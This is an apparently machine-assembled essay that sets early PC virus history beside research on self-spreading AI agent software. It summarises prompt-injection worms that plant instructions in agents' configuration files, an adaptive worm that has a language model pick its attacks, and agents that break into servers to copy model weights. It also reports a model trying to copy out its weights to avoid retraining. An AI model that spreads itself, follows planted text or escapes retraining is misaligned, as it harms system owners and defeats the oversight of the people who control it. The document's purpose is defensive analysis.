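# Early PC virus response as a precedent for handling self-propagating AI agent software

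## How boot-sector viruses spread by floppy disk

A computer virus is a program that copies itself by attaching to other programs or to the start-up code of a disk. Viruses began to circulate among personal computers in the early 1980s, on the floppy disks that people used to store programs and swap them with friends and colleagues. Nobody then sold a program to detect viruses, and anyone who found one had nowhere to report it. Antivirus products, shared names for viruses, counts of infected machines, emergency teams and criminal laws all came later, and at very different speeds.

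People now compare this episode with AI agents (language models connected to tools that let them act on computers) because software built on such agents can also copy itself from system to system, and somebody again has to catch, name, count and remove it. But floppy disks moved only as fast as the people carrying them. In *Computer Viruses* (1995), White, Kephart and Chess of IBM already expected that viruses on worldwide networks would require a faster response than humans could probably give.

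Floppy-disk viruses needed people at every step, since somebody had to carry the disk and somebody had to start a computer with it in the drive. A worm, by contrast, is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network without a person's help. It also leaves other programs unaltered, which *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) treats as the clear difference between worms and viruses.

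### What happens when a computer starts from a floppy disk

When a computer is switched on, its working memory holds no operating system, so it can run only a small program that the manufacturer has stored permanently in a chip, the ROM. On an IBM PC, according to the annotated disassembly in Computer Archeology's *Stoned Computer Virus*, this program tests the hardware, copies the first sector of the start-up disk into memory and runs whatever code is there. This boot sector holds only 512 bytes, and its normal job is to load the rest of the operating system from the disk. The same ROM can therefore start a new operating system as long as its author supplies a boot sector. But before running the sector, the ROM that Computer Archeology examined checks only whether it begins with a jump instruction, and a virus can begin with one too.

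Code in the boot sector runs before the operating system loads, so a virus there controls the machine before any protective program can start. Spafford notes that a virus that becomes active early in the start-up sequence can get around activity monitors, which are programs that stay in memory and warn of actions such as an attempt to rewrite a boot sector. Personal computers of the period also had no hardware protection for memory, so a virus could alter the monitor itself.

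A boot-sector virus runs before the operating system loads, and on the PC it keeps control afterward through the interrupt table, a list of addresses in ordinary memory that any program can change. To read a disk, a program looks up the disk routine's address in this table and calls it. The virus copies itself to a part of memory that other programs are unlikely to overwrite, replaces the disk routine's address with its own, and calls the real routine after doing its own work. From then on, every program that accesses a disk runs the virus first.

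An infected floppy can spread a boot-sector virus even if it doesn't contain an operating system. An ordinary data disk also has a boot sector, with code that displays a message asking for a start-up disk. By the time that message appears, an infected disk has already loaded the virus into memory. This typically happened when a computer restarted with a forgotten floppy in the drive. CIAC's *Computer Virus Information Update* (1998), from the US Energy Department's computer incident team, was still warning about it in the days of Windows 95.

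### Elk Cloner

Rich Skrenta, a high-school student of about fifteen near Pittsburgh, wrote Elk Cloner for the Apple II. He had been handing out pirated games that he had altered to show taunting messages, and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The father of the virus* (2007) tells it from an interview with him, many of his friends had started refusing his disks. He needed a way to alter a disk without ever holding it. In an interview from 2000 that appears in Priceonomics' *The first truly viral computer viruses were spread through floppy disks*, Skrenta described the idea as leaving "a residue in the operating system of the school's Apple II", which would reach the next user who did not restart the machine. He wrote the program over a winter break and began passing it round his school and a local computer club in early 1982. (Spafford dates the release to 1981, and so do some other histories.)

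*The Program with a Personality* (Levy and Crandall, 2020) analyzes the code that Skrenta preserved and gives the best account of how Elk Cloner worked. The Apple II starts in several stages, and instead of replacing the first sector, the virus puts a 51-byte loader in a later sector of the start-up area that many disks leave empty. The main code sits in six sectors further along. The virus changes a single instruction in DOS, Apple's disk operating system, so that the first command DOS carries out during start-up jumps to the loader, which brings the main code into memory. People still call Elk Cloner a boot-sector virus, and the effect is the same, since starting from the disk runs the virus.

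Once in memory, Elk Cloner intercepts the DOS commands CATALOG, which lists the files on a disk, and LOAD and BLOAD, which fetch a program. Skrenta had seen his friends sit down at a school computer that was already running, put in a disk and type one of these commands. The virus copies itself only when the user types one of them, not as soon as a disk goes into the drive, as popular accounts often say.

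At that moment the virus reads the disk sector where DOS keeps its table of contents. More than a third of that sector is unused, and Elk Cloner keeps its records there. If one spare byte already holds the virus's version number, the disk is infected and the virus does not infect it again. Otherwise it writes in the number, copies its code to the disk, makes the same one-instruction change to the disk's copy of DOS, and then carries out the command, so the user sees the expected list of files.

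Another spare byte counts how many times someone has started a computer from that disk. From the tenth start onwards, every fifth start causes a small oddity, such as inverted text or a faint click from the speaker. Most of these could pass for a hardware fault, and they disappear at the next start. On the fiftieth start, the virus displays a poem beginning "Elk Cloner: The program with a personality", but only if the user presses the control and reset keys together. The count returns to zero at the seventy-ninth start.

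Skrenta also gave each batch of infected disks its own serial number, so that if he ever found the virus again he could tell which batch it had come from. This was a crude way to track the outbreak, and only Skrenta, who had caused it, was in a position to use it. When his mathematics teacher found the virus on a disk, he accused Skrenta of breaking into his office. That was a reasonable guess, since the teacher had never heard of a program that could spread by itself.

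Skrenta heard of Elk Cloner victims for years, including a sailor in the first Gulf War. Levy and Crandall searched 9,368 disk images from online Apple II collections and found 2,422 that could have carried the virus, but none did. This is weak evidence about how far it spread in 1982, since these are only the disks that collectors happened to preserve decades later. But it fits with how easily the chain of infection broke, since restarting the machine with a clean disk or switching off the power wiped the virus from memory.

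Elk Cloner counts as the first personal-computer virus "in the wild", meaning that it spread among ordinary users, not only in a laboratory or a collection. It was probably not the first one written. Apple II History, citing a book by David Ferbrache, describes a 1980 Apple II virus that also intercepted CATALOG. Its author wrote it for research and never released it. The distinction became important as the number of viruses grew. By 1995 there were thousands for DOS, the PC's operating system, and White and colleagues had met fewer than one in ten of them in a real incident.

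### Brain, and what came after it

Brain appeared in 1986 and infected the IBM PC. Its boot sector contained the names Basit and Amjad, the address of a firm called Brain Computer Services in Lahore, Pakistan, telephone numbers, and an invitation to make contact for "vaccination". In *Chapter 7 (c) Brain*, Robert Slade warned that this text did not prove authorship, since anyone could have added it. He also doubted the usual stories that the virus was written to punish software pirates, but he had no first-hand account to go on. Basit and Amjad, who are brothers, later said they had written the virus. In an interview quoted by Priceonomics, Amjad Farooq Alvi said the motive was to see how far it would travel. American universities began to notice it in the autumn of 1987.

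*A History Of Computer Viruses* (Highland, 1997) reprints a 1989 technical study based on a full disassembly of the Brain virus. Brain is too long for one sector, so it puts its first part in the boot sector and stores the rest, along with the disk's original boot sector, in three clusters (six sectors) elsewhere on the disk. It marks those clusters as bad so that DOS will not use them. At start-up it reserves the top 7 kilobytes of memory, takes over the disk entry in the interrupt table, and runs the original boot sector so that the computer starts normally. From then on it checks floppies as programs read them, looking for the hexadecimal number 1234 near the beginning of the boot sector. It infects any disk without that mark, unless the disk is write-protected.

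So far this resembles Elk Cloner, although Brain needs only a disk read, not a particular command. Brain was new in that it hid itself, and Slade calls it the first "stealth" virus. When a program on an infected machine tries to read the boot sector of an infected disk, Brain returns the saved original, so the user or a program searching for viruses sees a clean sector. Nobody can therefore trust an inspection carried out on a machine where the virus is running. The examiner has to start the machine from a clean, write-protected disk before inspecting anything. Yet Brain also changes the name of each infected disk to "(C) Brain", which anyone who lists the files can see.

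Brain infected only 360-kilobyte floppy disks, never hard disks. It could destroy data, though it was not written to do so. If a disk had only one free cluster left, the virus would normally take that cluster and the next two, overwriting any part of a file stored there.

Newspapers got much of this wrong, and Highland blames the lack of samples, which are captured copies of a malicious program kept for analysis. Most people writing about Brain had no sample, and several who had one never analysed it properly. Some claimed falsely that Brain demanded a ransom or that it infected hard disks. A variant that did infect hard disks reached Highland by post in late 1988, on a disk of free software.

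Samples also supply signatures, the patterns of bytes or text that a scanner uses to recognise a known malicious program. Spafford also uses the word for the mark that a virus leaves to recognise its own infections, such as Brain's 1234. The choice of pattern affects which versions of a virus a scanner can detect. In November 1988 a version of Brain infected about 300 library disks at the University of Houston's business school. When Highland compared it with the earlier Delaware version, only the message differed. A scanner searching for the Lahore address would have missed the Houston version, but a search for the working code would have found both.

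Later boot-sector viruses removed Brain's main limitation. Stoned, which IBM first saw in an incident in 1989, infects the hard disk as well as floppies. After one start from an infected floppy, the virus runs every time the PC starts from its hard disk and copies itself to floppies in the first drive. About one time in eight, a start from an infected floppy displays "Your PC is now Stoned!" Michelangelo, found in New Zealand in early 1991, spreads in much the same way but overwrites parts of the hard disk if the PC starts on 6 March, a date that caused worldwide alarm in 1992.

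### What set the speed

White and colleagues describe the spread of a virus with two rates: how often an infected machine infects another, and how soon somebody finds the infection and cleans it up. For a boot-sector virus, the first rate depends on both how often people exchange disks and how often a machine starts with one of those disks in the drive.

In this example, with figures made up to keep the arithmetic easy, a Stoned-type virus spreads through an office where every PC has a hard disk. Each PC passes on five floppies a week to other PCs, and one in fifty of these is in the drive when the receiving PC starts. An infected PC therefore infects others at a rate, *b*, of 5 × 1/50 = 0.1 a week, or one every ten weeks. Users find and clean an infection after twenty weeks on average, so the removal rate, *d*, is 1/20 = 0.05 a week. As long as vulnerable machines are plentiful, the number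 of infected ones has a doubling time of 0.69/(*b* − *d*) weeks, or about fourteen weeks here.

If people swap twice as many disks, *b* rises to 0.2 and the doubling time drops to between four and five weeks. If they instead leave floppies in the drive half as often, *b* falls to 0.05, the same as *d*, and the number of infections stops growing. If users find infections after eight weeks, *d* is 0.125 and the virus dies out. Removing infections slightly faster than new ones appear is enough to eliminate the virus, even if it still spreads to some PCs. The magazine Compute! (1991) suggested a free remedy, keeping the floppy drive door open while the PC started, which brings *b* to zero for a pure boot-sector virus.

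The example is too pessimistic in assuming that disks go to machines at random. People mostly swapped disks with the same few colleagues, whose machines would soon already have the virus. White and colleagues found that when sharing is this local, a virus can spread very slowly worldwide, with even roughly linear growth. Their records from several hundred thousand PCs support this, showing that DOS viruses took months or years to become widespread. Form, a boot-sector virus that infected hard disks and floppies of every kind, was first seen in an incident in 1990, but its prevalence didn't begin to rise significantly until more than a year later. It later became the most common virus in the world.

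Brain, by contrast, declined as hard disks became standard. People seldom started a PC from a floppy, and when they did, it was usually for maintenance. They then restarted from the hard disk, which cleared the virus from memory. The IBM researchers saw Brain several times in the PCs they monitored between mid-1988 and mid-1990, and once more in early 1992.

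## What self-propagating AI agent software can do

The Brain virus took up about 3.5 kilobytes, small enough for any IBM PC to run. Software that spreads with the help of a language model varies far more in size. Some of it is a page of text, and some includes an AI model of more than 100 gigabytes. Size largely determines which machines can run a copy, and therefore where somebody could stop it.

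At the small end is the prompt-borne worm, which is text that makes an AI agent act on it and pass it on to other agents. An adaptive worm is a program that breaks into computers over a network, as worms have done for decades, but uses a language model to choose its attack on each one. A weight-carrying replicator is an AI agent that copies its own model, or downloads it afresh, onto each new machine and runs there. (The weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, and they make up nearly all of its files.)

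Real programs can mix these. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents that copy themselves without copying any model weights. They don't have to transfer large files, but they depend on a model run by someone else, who could cut them off.

Researchers have built working examples of all three kinds in laboratories. In each case they instructed the software to spread and supplied things it would otherwise have had to find or make, such as machines with known flaws.

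### Prompt-borne worms

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built the best-known early example in 2024 and named it Morris II, after the worm that spread across the internet in 1988. It spread among AI email assistants that search old messages before drafting a reply. When an assistant retrieved a message containing the worm, the worm's text caused the assistant to copy it into the outgoing email, which carried it to the next assistant. Morris II did not take lasting control of an assistant, so each assistant stopped spreading the worm once it no longer retrieved that message.

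*ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) got past this limit by targeting an agent's configuration. The attack used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, which had more than 40,000 active copies at the time. OpenClaw can execute commands and exchange messages on more than 50 chat services. At the start of every session, it loads a set of plain text files containing its instructions, without checking who wrote them. ClawWorm arrives as a message in a shared channel and gets the agent to add the worm's text to one of these files. From the next session on, the agent follows the added instructions and sends them to other agents it encounters. The file serves the same purpose as the boot sector did for Brain, because its contents take effect at every start.

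The two success rates cited for ClawWorm, 85% and 64.5%, come from different versions of the paper. The first version reports that 85% of 180 trials succeeded, all with a single language model, Minimax M2.5. Zhang and colleagues then ran 1,800 trials on four models and got 64.5%. The current version, which renames the worm AgentWorm, reports an average of 63% over 2,250 trials on five models. The worm still succeeds in 84% of trials with Minimax M2.5, but the average now includes models on which it succeeds less often, down to 40% for Kimi K2.5. A trial succeeded only if the agent wrote the text into its file, acted on it after a restart and then passed it on.

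The researchers infected the first agent by hand, prepared the web pages and add-on packages that the worm used, and announced each newcomer to the channel. All the agents ran on one physical machine and talked through a simulated group chat. But the researchers used the unmodified public version of OpenClaw, and nobody intervened after the first infection.

A floppy virus copies its bytes exactly, but a prompt-borne worm may change as it spreads because a language model that retypes a text tends to paraphrase it. Zhang and colleagues followed chains of up to five infections and found that when the worm travelled as retyped text, 74% of the steps succeeded and the average chain was three steps long. When the agents only recommended an add-on package from OpenClaw's public marketplace, the text inside the package stayed intact and 96% of the steps succeeded. The marketplace is therefore the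 worm's most reliable route, but a single operator could block the worm there.

Zhang and colleagues estimated what this would mean for all 40,000 agents using a model with an infection rate and a removal rate, much like the one White and colleagues applied to PC viruses. If each infected agent deals with five others per round of contacts, it infects between 2.0 and 4.2 of them at first, depending on the language model. Even if owners cleaned half of all infected agents in every round, the outbreak would settle at 37% to 58% of the population. By the same formula, owners would have to clean at least two-thirds per round to eliminate the worm, even with the most resistant language model. These figures are probably too high, since they assume that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. A worm should spread more slowly if agents mostly meet in the same few chat groups, just as PC viruses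 spread more slowly because people swapped disks locally.

A prompt-borne worm has no model of its own and can do only what the receiving agent can already do, so an owner can stop it by restricting that agent's powers. Zhang and colleagues propose checking the configuration files for unauthorised changes and requiring a person's consent before an agent runs commands or fetches web pages. They argue that cleaning alone won't prevent a large outbreak, and that owners need to keep the worm out of the configuration, for example by running the agent in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) deals with worms that cross from one agent platform to another, so fixing one product may not be enough.

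### Adaptive worms

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so it stops spreading once administrators have repaired the flaws it relies on. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that instead gets its attacks from a language model. The worm uses each infected machine to gather information about others on the network, which it passes to the model. It then tries the attack the model proposes and gives the model the result to use in the next attempt.

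The program can run on almost anything, including small internet-connected devices, but the model needs a powerful graphics processor (GPU), in this case one with 80 gigabytes of memory. The worm installs the model only on machines with a suitable GPU, and copies on weaker machines send their queries there. Guan and colleagues used an open-weight model from 2025, which anyone can download and run, and did not retrain it.

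Their test network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual machines running various versions of Linux and Windows. They started the worm from one machine and left it alone for seven days, and did this 15 times. On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chains reached seven generations. (Guan and colleagues also write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that is 23.1 as a share of 31.3. As a share of 33 it is 70%.)

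Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take over a machine worked. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code for it. Other copies of the worm made up for these failures by retrying the same machines later. The number of infected machines at first grew roughly linearly, not exponentially, and growth slowed as only the difficult machines remained.

The worm could also exploit flaws published after its model was trained. Guan and colleagues added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, and let the worm read the published descriptions. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm like this could therefore exploit a new flaw within days of its publication, before many administrators have fixed it.

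The worm had a good deal of help. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. A library of attack guidance supplied knowledge that the small model lacked. Ready-made tools did most of the copying, and the worm used them to copy itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over. The researchers also answered the worm's queries from their own shared pool of GPUs, so the main experiment did not depend on the worm's ability to install its model. They tested that step separately, on machines with real GPUs, and it worked in 68.8% of 32 attempts. But they did not try to hide the worm, whereas a criminal presumably would.

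The worm rewrote its own code several times after failed attempts, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine it was running on. Guan and colleagues had to put every containment measure outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not alter it. Anyone who later studies a captured copy will need to do the same.

An adaptive worm of this design has no central server for defenders to shut down, and no AI company can refuse its requests. Surviving copies can reinfect cleaned machines. The worm's need for GPUs is a weakness, though. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having one, and a copy on any other machine cannot plan an attack unless it can reach a GPU elsewhere. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that several older measures still block the worm's paths: dividing a network into segments, cancelling stolen passwords,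 isolating infected machines and patching.

### Weight-carrying replicators

A replicator that carries its own model weights has to break into a machine, copy its model and agent program onto it, and get the model running. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues divided this ability into 86 tasks in a benchmark called RepliBench. They concluded that the five models they tested posed no credible threat yet, though the models passed many of the tasks and were improving quickly. The same year, a team at Fudan University found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, but these systems already had access to where the copies would go.

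*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Palisade Research gave an agent a single prompt. It told the agent to break into another machine by finding the flaw in its web application and obtaining login details, then set up a working copy of a model there. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered a query.

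| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
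| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

People often quote this result as a rise from 6% to 81% within a year. Those figures are for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, neither of which copied itself. Their weights are on the servers of their developer, Anthropic, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, instead. They had OpenAI's GPT models do the same, for the same reason. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, and the most successful of these was one of the smaller ones, with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

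The copies could go on to make further copies. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada, and it copied itself to servers in the United States, then Finland, then India, using a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no one intervened until the researchers ended the experiment. But most attempts failed in their repeated tests with the larger Qwen model. Excluding refusals, 19% of attempts succeeded at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, about one run in a thousand would complete all three steps with one try at each, although a real replicator could keep trying.

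The targets were easy to break into. Each ran one application with one simple flaw and no further defences, and the application stored login details for the machine itself, which real applications rarely do. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports a similar outside objection that the test environments were too soft. The agent was also given the name of its target, and every target had a GPU with enough memory for the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory is probably finding servers with such GPUs that are both reachable and vulnerable. They did not test whether an agent could find them.

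Once such a copy is running, it needs nothing from outside, so shutting down the machine it came from does not affect it. Defenders have more options while the copy is being made. In some runs the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of transferring it from the previous machine, although nobody had suggested this. Such a site could refuse the download if it could distinguish it from the many legitimate ones. Companies that rent out GPU servers could disconnect a machine if they noticed that a model had appeared on it without the customer's knowledge.

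### The objection about model size

Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that replicators were an immediate threat, because copying large models is slow and easy to notice. Qwen3.5-122B's files total about 119 gigabytes, roughly 33 million times the size of the Brain virus. Transferring them would take more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second, or about 16 minutes at 1 gigabit per second.

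In an ordinary office, a 119-gigabyte transfer to a machine that then runs its GPU at full load ought to attract attention. But Air and colleagues point out that large model transfers are routine wherever people run AI systems, which is where the suitable GPUs are. Each replication in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes.

Smaller models weaken the objection further. A model with 9 billion parameters, stored at four bits per parameter (a common form of compression), takes up about 4.5 gigabytes and would take six minutes to transfer over the slower connection. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study for Anthropic, examined whether models of this size could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and TV boxes. In its tests, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

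*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two more of the company's experiments. In one, the researchers divided Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, among 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it slowly. A replicator that worked like this would need 15 infected boxes to run each copy of its model.

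The other experiment tested whether an AI worm could spread. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, put the worm on one and told it to find the others and set up a working model on each. With GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could carry out many of the steps but not the whole sequence. Notes left by earlier copies for later ones raised the smaller models' success rate at the set-up task from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%.

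The models small enough to run on cheap devices could not complete the cycle, but a larger open-weight model did. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the level of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think small replicators may be possible soon afterwards. They estimate that the number of infected devices would take days to double, which they consider slow. But they expect such a replicator to be hard to shut down, because it would have no central point and could work out how to use unfamiliar devices.

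Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, found the experiment unconvincing. He objected that Anthropic's own test software had launched the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The first two points matter little if the worry is deliberate release, since an attacker would also launch the software and tell it to spread. The missing login is a more serious problem, because the worm of Guan and colleagues failed most often at taking over a machine, and Anthropic's test left out much of that step. Some cheap devices are poorly secured, but the experiment does not show how many of them a small model could get into.

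### Cases in the wild

The worms and replicators described here all stayed on test machines, as did the Apple II virus of 1980, which its author never released. The experiments show what the software can do under favourable conditions, but they can't show whether anyone has released something similar. Attackers already use AI agents. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, in which a manipulated copy of its Claude Code agent carried out 80% to 90% of the operations on its own. They treat the campaign as evidence of what AI can do in an attack, not as an example of a worm.

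Releasing a replicator would not require much money. According to Air and colleagues, a server that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for one or two dollars an hour, and both the model and the agent program they used with it are free to download. The harder parts would be finding vulnerable machines with enough computing power and getting past defences that the tests left out.

An AI agent might also begin to copy itself without anyone asking. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to the end of 2025, although success on its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Other researchers have provoked such attempts in an experiment with Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80%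 of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman still described self-propagating agents that run small models on household devices as something that might soon become possible. Their forecast runs to the end of 2026, so its deadline had not passed as of 5 December.

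## Recognising that there is a problem

Before anyone can stop a self-copying program, somebody has to notice it and convince others that it exists. With personal-computer viruses, this took about six years. Elk Cloner began circulating in early 1982, and in the spring of 1988 some well-known experts were still telling journalists that viruses were a myth.

No institution responded to Elk Cloner. Rich Skrenta designed it to stay hidden at first so that it would spread beyond its first victim, as he explained in an interview that Priceonomics quotes. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A quarter century of tech bugs*, it spread from his friends' computers to his mathematics teacher's and later to those of strangers. The teacher suspected a break-in, and the strangers had nobody to ask about the problem.

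Later Apple II viruses confused people too. *A Computer Virus Primer* (Spafford, Heaphy and Ferbrache, 1989) describes how one called Festering Hate infected a communications program, which users then mistook for a Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a useful one. A Trojan horse doesn't copy itself, so anyone who made this mistake would probably have deleted that program without checking any others.

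### Fred Cohen's experiments

On 3 November 1983, Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, had the idea of writing a virus for a weekly seminar on computer security. His adviser, Len Adleman, suggested the name, which David Gerrold had already used for unwanted computer code in a 1972 novel. Cohen's definition in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1987) also covers viruses whose copies differ from the original.

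Cohen wrote his first virus in eight hours, for a VAX 11/750, a computer that many people shared through the Unix operating system. Unix lets each user alter only certain files, while an administrator can alter all of them. He put the virus at the start of a new graphics program and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. Anyone who ran the program ran the virus first, and the virus could copy itself into any program that person was allowed to change. Other users who ran those programs passed it on. Once an administrator ran an infected program, the virus could alter anything on the machine.

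Cohen did this five times. Each time he gained full privileges within an hour; the average was under 30 minutes and the fastest was under five minutes. An infection took less than half a second, so nobody noticed a delay, and even people who knew about the test caught the virus. He deliberately avoided exploiting any flaw in Unix, and the virus did only what the person running it had permission to do. When he later measured how people shared programs on such machines, he found that administrators tended to try a new program as soon as someone announced it.

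Cohen triggered every infection by hand, recorded where the virus went and removed it afterwards. But when he announced the results, the administrators banned all further security experiments on the machine, including recording software that could have tracked a virus. Programmers working with him then prepared versions of the virus for three other operating systems, each of which took six to 30 hours. After several months of negotiation, administrators refused permission to test those as well, and the security officer would not even read the proposals.

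The administrators had some reason for caution, since other people depended on a machine that Cohen could take over in five minutes. Their refusal to let him study activity logs with the private details removed is harder to defend, because studying logs could not have infected anything. Cohen called it a fear reaction. In July 1984 he got two weeks on a different computer, a Univac 1108 with military-style security levels, and his virus moved from a lower level to a higher one.

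Cohen presented his work at a conference in Toronto that September and also proved that no program can identify every virus without error. The subject reached a wider public in March 1985, when Scientific American printed a letter from two Italian programmers explaining how a virus for personal computers could work. The US National Security Agency and military groups had been discussing viruses at classified conferences since that year, as McLellan reported in *Computer Systems Under Siege* (1988), on the front page of the New York Times business section.

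Researchers had demonstrated viruses on large shared computers before the first PC outbreak. As late as November 1989, Spafford and colleagues knew of no virus on such a machine outside an experiment. The outbreaks happened on PCs, which had no permission system to block a virus.

### The first outbreaks

Brain spread for at least a year before an American university noticed it. Spafford and colleagues date its first infection to January 1986, but Amjad Alvi, who co-wrote the virus, gave a later date. In BuzzFeed News' *The Story of the World's First Free Range Computer*, he recalled leaving an infected disk at a hospital in Quetta, Pakistan, in the autumn of 1986. By early 1987 the virus had reached a technical college in Brisbane, Australia. Roger Thompson, a security expert there, looked for it on the hard drive, found nothing and decided it was not a virus. When he put in another floppy,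 he found Brain on that one too.

Brain's message included telephone numbers, but Alvi remembered waiting two years for the first call, which came from a student reporter at Miami University in Ohio.

The University of Delaware's computer centre heard about the Brain virus on 22 October 1987, a day or two after people elsewhere on campus had found it. The virus was noticed because it labelled disks "(c) Brain", according to Solomon's *A Brief History of PC Viruses*. On 20 November Online Today, the news service of the dial-up network CompuServe, reported a boot-sector virus on the Commodore Amiga, another make of home computer. Online Today's *Computer Virus Epidemic 1987-1991* collects these reports and shows how quickly more followed.

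Lehigh University in Pennsylvania found its virus later that November. The computer centre lent out program disks, and the students at the counter noticed that more of them were being returned because they would not start a computer. Assistants in the computer laboratory were also seeing more hard-disk failures. According to Highland, the assistants then saw that COMMAND.COM, a file that DOS needs to start, had too recent a date on the remaining library disks. They compared it with the original and found the virus. It erased disks after infecting four others, so people noticed the damage almost at once. Some students had already taken infected disks home for the holiday.

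At the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, a familiar program suddenly became too large to fit into memory. It had a virus that could infect most DOS programs but, because of a mistake by its author, could not detect when it had already infected one common type, so it added another 1,808 bytes each time such a program ran. Some programs contained 300 or 400 copies of the virus, and 400 copies take up about 720 kilobytes, more than the 640 that DOS could normally use. Yisrael Radai of the university dated the discovery to 24 December 1987, but Yuval Rakavy, the student who took the virus apart, told McLellan that a friend first asked him for help on 30 December. Rakavy immediately recognised it as a virus because, he said, he had known of viruses for years from the letter in Scientific American, which he had either read or read about.

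The mistake was lucky for the virus's victims. Starting in 1988, the virus would delete any program that someone tried to run on a Friday the 13th, and the first such day, 13 May, was still more than four months away.

All three universities found their viruses through signs that the virus writers had left carelessly or on purpose: a label, a changed date and a file that kept growing. Less conspicuous viruses had more time to spread. Solomon thinks that Stoned, Jerusalem and another virus, Cascade, were able to spread undetected in 1988 and so become permanently common.

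People could notice a virus much sooner where somebody was already watching. On Friday 5 February 1988 a user put an Apple Macintosh file on a CompuServe forum. The next night a subscriber, Glenn McPherson, posted a warning that the file had altered his system software, and the forum's administrator, Neil Shapiro, removed it early on Sunday. About 40 people had downloaded it. A week after the upload, members had taken the program apart and confirmed that it was a virus, written to display a message of peace on 2 March. McPherson could post his warning on the forum, and Shapiro had the authority to act on it. But the virus had already spread by other routes, and in March the software company Aldus had to recall or rework about 5,000 packages that contained it.

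### Why nobody connected the cases

Viruses for different makes of computer had no code in common, and their victims had little reason to talk to one another. People who did try to connect the cases could link unrelated viruses. In January 1988, Online Today suggested that an Amiga club in Tampa, Florida, might have the same virus as the Hebrew University, although the club's virus ran on Amigas and the university's ran on IBM PCs.

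Kenneth van Wyk, a consultant at Lehigh University's computing centre who later founded the VIRUS-L mailing list, wrote in his warning about the Lehigh virus that users had told him of similar problems at other universities. He had no idea where the virus came from. He felt the need to add, "This is not a joke." The Hacker's Encyclopedia's *Virus Report* (1998) reprints his message.

Many infections also did too little harm for anyone to investigate, and victims with something to lose kept quiet. Companies hit by a virus generally did not disclose it, according to Time's *Invasion of the Data Snatchers* of September 1988. McLellan's reports of infections at IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Apple came from security consultants. Solomon, who sold antivirus software, describes a corporate victim visiting his office in January 1989 while television crews were there looking for someone to film. The man's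 company wanted anonymity, so Solomon's staff pretended that he worked for them. British Rail went public about an outbreak at that time and regretted it, because journalists pestered its PC support person long afterwards.

It was also no one's job to put the cases together. The obvious candidate in the United States was the National Bureau of Standards, which promoted computer security in civilian agencies and private companies. One of its senior specialists told McLellan that everyone was very vulnerable but, citing limited resources, said the bureau planned no immediate recommendation. The National Security Agency was asking affected colleges for details of the viruses and might have seen a pattern, but its earlier discussions were secret. At Lehigh, student assistants in a computer laboratory found the virus.

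### The doubters

On 10 February 1988 Online Today ran a story headed "Computer virus called fraud". Jan Harold Brunvand, a University of Utah professor who studied urban legends, said he had found no evidence for the reports and compared them to the tale of the cat in the microwave oven. Online Today also reported that nobody had yet produced a copy of a virus, although Shapiro had removed one from CompuServe's own forum three days earlier.

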